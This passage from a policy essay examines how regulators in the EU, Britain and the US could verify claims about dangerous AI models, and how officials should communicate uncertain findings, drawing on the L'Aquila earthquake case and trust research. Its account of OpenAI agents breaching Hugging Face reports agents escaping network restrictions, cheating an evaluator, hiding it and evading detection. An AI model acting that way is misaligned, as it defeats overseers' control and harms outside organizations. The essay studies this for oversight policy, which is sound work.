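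Those interim measures require a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, so the Commission could not use them against a developer that had followed every rule, even if its model was dangerous. Under Article 93, the Commission could still ask that developer to restrict or withdraw the model where this is "necessary and appropriate," but it could ask for measures to reduce the risk only if an evaluation had already raised serious concern.

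### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious occasion to use these powers came when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The breach was an event rather than a claim about what a model might do, but officials had to answer similar questions about whether the account was true, how capable the agents were and whether it could happen again.

The agents' activity began well before the disclosure. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Semafor's *OpenAI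 hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and handed their work on to two later generations, which went undetected for weeks.

The panel that wrote this account is a UN body, separate from the EU's panel. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The panel published the brief on September 21, 2026, as an "advance unedited version," timed for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. That was at least seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and about four weeks after investigators released a detailed report on the breach.

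The UN panel relied mainly on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research on AI agents. It ran no new tests, so it could produce its brief quickly once METR had finished, but a mistake in METR's investigation could easily have carried over into the brief. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, but it described practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

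The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was more dramatic. In it, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The release also says that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the other research the panel reviewed.

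In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats the breach mainly as a fault in the models and gives too little attention to OpenAI's oversight of them. They also question why the panel chose this case and criticize how little outsiders can see of its work. The press release does say that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so the panel did not ignore the company's conduct.

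Still, the disagreement affects which checks to order. If the main cause was poor isolation, inspectors should examine OpenAI's networks. If training had taught the agents to break rules, inspectors should also put the same models in a properly sealed environment and see whether they try again. The UN panel couldn't order either check, but the Commission might have been able to order both if the Act covered the models.

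### What the EU did about it

The European Commission announced the members of its panel on June 1 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore existed when OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the detailed rules for evaluations did not take effect until August 10. If officials had begun that day and kept to the fast timetable, they could have had test results by August 24. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* instead records a special meeting on October 9, where members discussed loss-of-control incidents, how easily people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

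Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. The article noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

The panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both companies about every instance of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes they had since made to their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

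Asking for information was a sensible way to start, because testers with the model but not the logs could have learned whether it was capable of the breach, but not how many other incidents there had been. However, the request relies on the companies to find and describe their own failures. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, for example about test results and computing power.

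The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on November 23. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and the members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The panel was still deciding what to work on first almost six months after its appointment. This is understandable for a new advisory body of 60 people, but it suggests that the panel was not yet ready to deliver a verdict within days.

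The panel has probably not issued a qualified alert. Neither its web page, last updated on November 5, nor the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions one. Outsiders can't be sure, because alerts aren't specifically listed among the panel documents that the Commission must publish. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing the number and dates of any alerts, even when it must keep their contents secret.

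Bengio sits on both panels, so they are not fully independent of each other. If both endorsed the same finding, officials should ask whether the panels had looked at separate evidence before treating this as two confirmations.

### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

Britain is in almost the opposite position to the EU. AISI has experienced testers and years of results for comparison, but it depends largely on developers to give it access. In September 2026, a committee of British MPs listed questions for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether pre-release safety testing should be "legally mandatory" and whether companies should be free to decide if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

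Voluntary access can be quicker than a legal order, as AISI's early start on Mythos Preview showed. But a developer can decline the next time, as happened with Mythos 5.1. The risk of refusal is greatest when a test might embarrass the developer or delay a profitable release, which is also when the public most needs an independent check.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also depends largely on voluntary access. The government as a whole may have more influence, since VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Developers may cooperate because they want government contracts or fear new restrictions. This informal pressure can work fast, but the public can't tell whether officials treated every company alike.

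On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check against.

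Auditing a company's controls is different from testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Like the embedded assessors, these auditors would save much time in a crisis only if their contracts covered urgent capability tests.

### Reporting an incident is not testing a model

New York and California require large developers to report certain safety incidents. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

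| Arrangement | What starts the process | Does it give officials access to the model? | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A qualified alert, or probably the Commission's own decision | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Two weeks to decide on a complete alert |
| AISI and CAISI | Largely an agreement with the developer | Only as far as the developer agrees | Whatever they agree |
| White House Accord | The company hires an auditor | No, the auditor works for the company | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 |
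| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Not through the duty to report | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Not through the duty to report | Generally 15 days |

Officials can learn from a report that something has gone wrong, and a short deadline makes it harder for a company to wait until the news is less damaging. But developers can report only what they have noticed. The later generations of agents in the Hugging Face breach went undetected for weeks, and a 72-hour deadline would not have helped during that time.

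These duties also do little about a claim that nobody has yet acted on. If a researcher announced that a model could help novices make a virus, there might be no incident to report. To check the claim, officials would need the right version of the model and someone able to test it. Even after an incident, they would still need to check the developer's report.

### What governments would need to have ready

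Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that reporting laws depend on a government that can act on the reports. Officials have to work out who or what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. The study tries to identify which of these abilities a government could improvise and which it would have to prepare in advance.

The researchers collected scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a government would need a given capability, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much the capability would help and what harm using it might do.

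They judged that verification, and all but one of the other capabilities they rated, would generally need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can provide more of what is needed. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

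These are weak results. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a large group of experts. Mengesha and colleagues say the specific rankings are tentative. They also assumed a generally competent government, so their figures don't show how well prepared the EU, Britain or the United States is. The conclusion about verification is still plausible, because nobody can build a good cyber range or vet a team of virologists in a weekend.

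Some of the missing preparation would take little effort. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and checking which working relationships with developers and foreign regulators already exist. They found that no body in Britain is clearly responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis.

In the EU, the panel could adopt a 48-hour voting procedure for urgent alerts. The AI Office could agree with the Board on how to consult it between meetings, draft a standard order for access to a model, and fill its standing list with testers who have already passed security checks. It could then rehearse the procedure with a willing developer, on a model that nobody is worried about, to find out which parts of the 14-day timetable are too optimistic.

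## What should the public be told before the answer is known?

Even on a fast timetable, an official check of an AI model could take two weeks, but people will want to know what to do on the first day. Officials may be tempted to reassure them. In L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, an official's reassurance went well beyond the evidence, and some people who relied on it died.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in October 2008, and by March 2009 there were about 100 a month. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists don't accept. On the morning of March 30, the regional civil protection agency announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but a magnitude-4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

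Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's expert Major Risks Commission in L'Aquila. He told a regional official by phone that "we want to reassure and calm people" (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019, *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*).

The experts met for an hour on the evening of March 31. *At fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports that, according to the minutes, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi said a repeat of the city's devastating 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded." Earlier that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had said in a television interview that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were favorable because they released energy. When the journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.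 Broadcasters ran the interview after the meeting, and the commission did not issue its usual written statement.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on April 5, another strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had grown up in a family that spent the night outdoors after any tremor. This time he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their apartment. At 3:32 a.m. on April 6, a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter, and destroyed their building.

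The evidence had never supported "no danger." In 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues studied similar swarms of tremors in three other parts of Italy and found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks were followed by a major earthquake within several days. Officials could reasonably have decided that a 2% risk didn't justify evacuating a city, while a family in a fragile building chose, just as reasonably, to sleep in the car for a night. But the family could only make that choice if somebody told them about the risk.

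In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Appeal judges acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld those decisions a year later (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015). The appeal judges accepted that official reassurances had been decisive in keeping some victims indoors, but held De Bernardinis alone responsible for those reassurances (Cartlidge, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015).

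It is hard to prove why any one person stayed inside. In a later civil case brought by victims' relatives (ANSA, *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths*, 2024), the appeal judges saw no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the seven young people who died (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*). Many of the city's buildings were also badly built, and the authorities had known this for years.

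Imperiale and Vanclay think the courts were too lenient with the scientists. They call the meeting a political stunt, and note that a regional councillor closed it by thanking the experts for statements that would let her reassure the public. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey was less critical in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. She considered the scientists' analysis technically correct, but said seismologists need to take responsibility for how people communicate their findings.

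An AI panel could do this by publishing its own written finding before any official gives an interview about it. The finding should also contain practical advice. The L'Aquila experts spent most of their hour on whether anyone could predict an earthquake, but the seismologist John Mutter told Hall that people already knew nobody could and "just want clear advice on what they should do."

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

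Officials often assume that people will lose faith in experts who admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower." Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

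| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and the vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers.

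When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. This puts a typical person who saw the range at roughly the 44th percentile of trust among people who saw the number alone, and a typical person who read the vague sentence at roughly the 29th. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

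On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)," and others saw only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but didn't trust it measurably less. The word "estimated" alone made no clear difference to how certain the figure seemed, so a panel can't rely on it to warn people that a finding is uncertain.

In the third experiment, trust in the number fell when people saw a range without a central estimate, or a central estimate followed by a plus-or-minus figure, but it didn't fall significantly when they saw a central estimate followed by the full range. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make people think the number was more uncertain, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. A panel should therefore explain what its range means in practice, for example whether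 its advice would be the same at both ends.

These were unalarming statistics about the present, and the participants were British. A warning about a possible attack might provoke stronger reactions. In a later survey experiment closer to an emergency, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 figures to 10,519 people. They again found that reporting a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source.

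Averages can also hide people who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, cites studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. Still, it is reasonable to trust a number somewhat less when it is uncertain.

### How strong is the "cry wolf" effect?

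Another worry is that people will ignore the next warning if this one turns out to be false. Tornado warnings are a good case for studying this effect, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

The results conflict. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that a county's false-alarm rate helped predict whether they had taken protective action. But the rate did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. If people didn't notice the false alarms, something else about their counties may explain their behavior.

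Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. But false alarms were common nearly everywhere in the survey area, averaging about 87% of warnings, so the researchers had little variation between counties to work with.

Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems because researchers control how many false alarms each person gets. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over many simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads against ice. The 354 participants showed a moderate cry wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

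So false alarms probably do some harm, but not enough to justify hiding a well-founded warning. Missed alarms hurt credibility too. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both kinds of error lowered trust in the US National Weather Service.

These results are useful for AI claims because early warnings about AI would often be wrong. In the earlier example of a quick test, a positive result left a 31% chance that the danger was real, so if officials issued a warning after every positive result, about 69% of the warnings would be false alarms. That is a little below the rate for tornado warnings, but people only have to take shelter for a short time after a tornado warning. Staff at a hospital that disconnected its computers for a week because of a false alarm would probably be much less forgiving, so officials should first recommend precautions that cause little disruption.

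### What does "likely" mean?

People understand words for probability very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." When Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies have tried using numbers instead. In January 1976, according to an article in a CIA journal, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main report series. The standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now assign a percentage range to each term for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a similar scale with different ranges.

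| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". A panel with members from both fields could easily repeat the 1951 mistake. It should print the number beside the word every time, because few people will look up the scale that defines the word.

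Probability describes how likely something is to be true, and confidence describes how good the evidence for that judgment is. A panel might put a model's success rate at 30% after 3 successes in 10 attempts or after 300 in 1,000, but it should be much more confident in the second estimate. This matters to a minister because another day of testing could change the first estimate a great deal but would hardly change the second.

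ODNI's *Analytic Standards* forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Someone skimming "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack." The IPCC also treats the two separately. It bases confidence on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree, and it expresses probability on the scale above.

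The panel also has to say what the probability refers to. If it announces a "70% chance that the model can break into hospital networks," some people will think seven in ten hospitals are about to be attacked.

### Speaking early or waiting for confirmation

People who favor early disclosure argue that rumors will spread whenever the public is told nothing. In L'Aquila, officials ordered Giuliani on March 30 to stop making public predictions, but they had little reliable information to offer instead. After the conflicting cryptography notices of December 2026, experts had to guess from a few sentences which systems were at risk. Secrecy can also make a sound decision look corrupt, as the WHO found with its 2009 flu committee. And defenders who hear nothing can't prepare, even if they need only an afternoon to change a setting.

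People who would rather wait for confirmation worry about causing panic and losing credibility. Some officials have also had legal reasons for caution. In Italy, an official could get into legal trouble for warning people as well as for reassuring them. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of Italian civil protection, ordered the evacuation of several villages in Tuscany after a swarm of tremors. No major earthquake followed, and prosecutors investigated him for causing public alarm.

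Fear isn't always harmful. Sleeping outdoors on April 5 might have looked like panic, but it would have saved lives. The risk that others will copy the finding is a better reason for silence than the risk of fear. If officials announce that a model has found a flaw in a particular product, criminals know where to look, even if the announcement leaves out the method.

Which side is right depends largely on whether the claim is already public and whether people can do anything about it. When a company or researcher has already made the claim publicly, officials can't keep it quiet, so they should respond on the first day. They might say only that they have not confirmed the claim, that testing has begun and that they will report again on Thursday. When the claim is still private and only a software maker can fix the problem, it makes sense to tell the maker first and the public a few days later.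 Officials should set the date for telling the public at the start and bring it forward if the claim leaks or attacks begin.

### A model interim finding

Here is how a panel might report on an invented claim:

> **Interim finding, March 5, 6 p.m.** If your organization uses Gateway A for remote access, turn off its web administration page tonight and require a second login step for all staff. The maker's website explains how. If you don't use Gateway A, you don't need to do anything new because of this claim. On March 2, a security company said that the AI model X could break into fully updated remote-access systems without human help. We tested the March 1 version of the model, without its safeguards, on two such systems in a laboratory. It broke into Gateway A in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30% (plausible range 12% to 54%). It failed in all 20 attempts on Gateway B, but this does not prove that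 Gateway B is safe. We have not tested the public version of the model, any other remote-access system, or a network whose staff were watching for intruders. We don't know whether anyone has used the model in a real attack. We think it is likely (about 70%) that the model, without safeguards, can break into up-to-date copies of Gateway A outside our laboratory. Our confidence in that judgment is low because one team did all the testing in three days on a single copy of Gateway A. The 70% is not the chance that someone will attack you. We will publish an update by noon on March 8, even if we have learned nothing new. We will not describe how the attack works until the maker has released a fix.

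The advice at the top takes little effort to follow, which matters because there is a 30% chance that the judgment is wrong. The range describes the test results, while the 70% is the panel's judgment about the world outside the laboratory. The panel would give the same advice at either end of the range and could add a sentence saying so.

The panel named Gateway A even though this might help attackers, because its users can protect themselves tonight. If no temporary protection existed, the panel would have a much stronger reason to wait for the repair before naming it.

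Before publishing, the panel could show the draft to five people who know nothing about the case and ask each what they would do and what the 70% refers to. This would take less than an hour. The panel should also write a one-sentence summary for journalists and ministers, who will otherwise write their own. "An AI model can probably break into one remote-access system, and its users should change two settings tonight" is short enough for a headline and doesn't go beyond the evidence.

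### Wording a correction

Suppose the panel then discovers a mistake in its test:

> **Correction, March 8, 11 a.m.** Check whether your copy of Gateway A has the January security update. If it does, you can turn the administration page back on. If it doesn't, leave the page off and install the update today. Everyone should keep the second login step, which also protects against stolen passwords. On March 5 we said it was likely (about a 70% chance) that model X could break into up-to-date copies of Gateway A. We now think this is very unlikely (about a 10% chance). We had mistakenly tested a copy that was missing the January update. When we tested a fully updated copy, the model failed in all 40 attempts. We are moderately confident in the new judgment. A second team checked the setup and ran half of the attempts, but the model might do better with a larger computing budget. We will publish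 the results with a larger budget by noon on March 15. Our March 5 finding is still on our website, marked as corrected.

ODNI requires analysts to say how a judgment differs from their earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change. The correction therefore gives both the old probability and the new one. Calling it an "update" or saying that "the situation has evolved" would be misleading, because the situation was the same on March 5 and the panel had got it wrong. Announcing that there had never been any danger would also be wrong, since the model can still break into copies that lack the January update.

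If the panel made no mistake but later tests changed its view, it should say that instead. Even if the panel is perfectly calibrated, about three in ten of the claims it rates at 70% will be false. If it keeps a public list of its past probabilities and how each case turned out, people can check whether false alarms have been more common than those probabilities implied. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism and increase trust.

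A panel will sometimes have to correct a notice that understated the danger, and it may find this kind of mistake harder to admit if it told people they didn't need to do anything. If the model broke into Gateway B on March 7, the panel shouldn't wait for the update it had promised for March 8. The notice could begin, "On March 5 we told people who don't use Gateway A that they didn't need to do anything new. That advice was wrong for users of Gateway B, who should turn off its administration page now."
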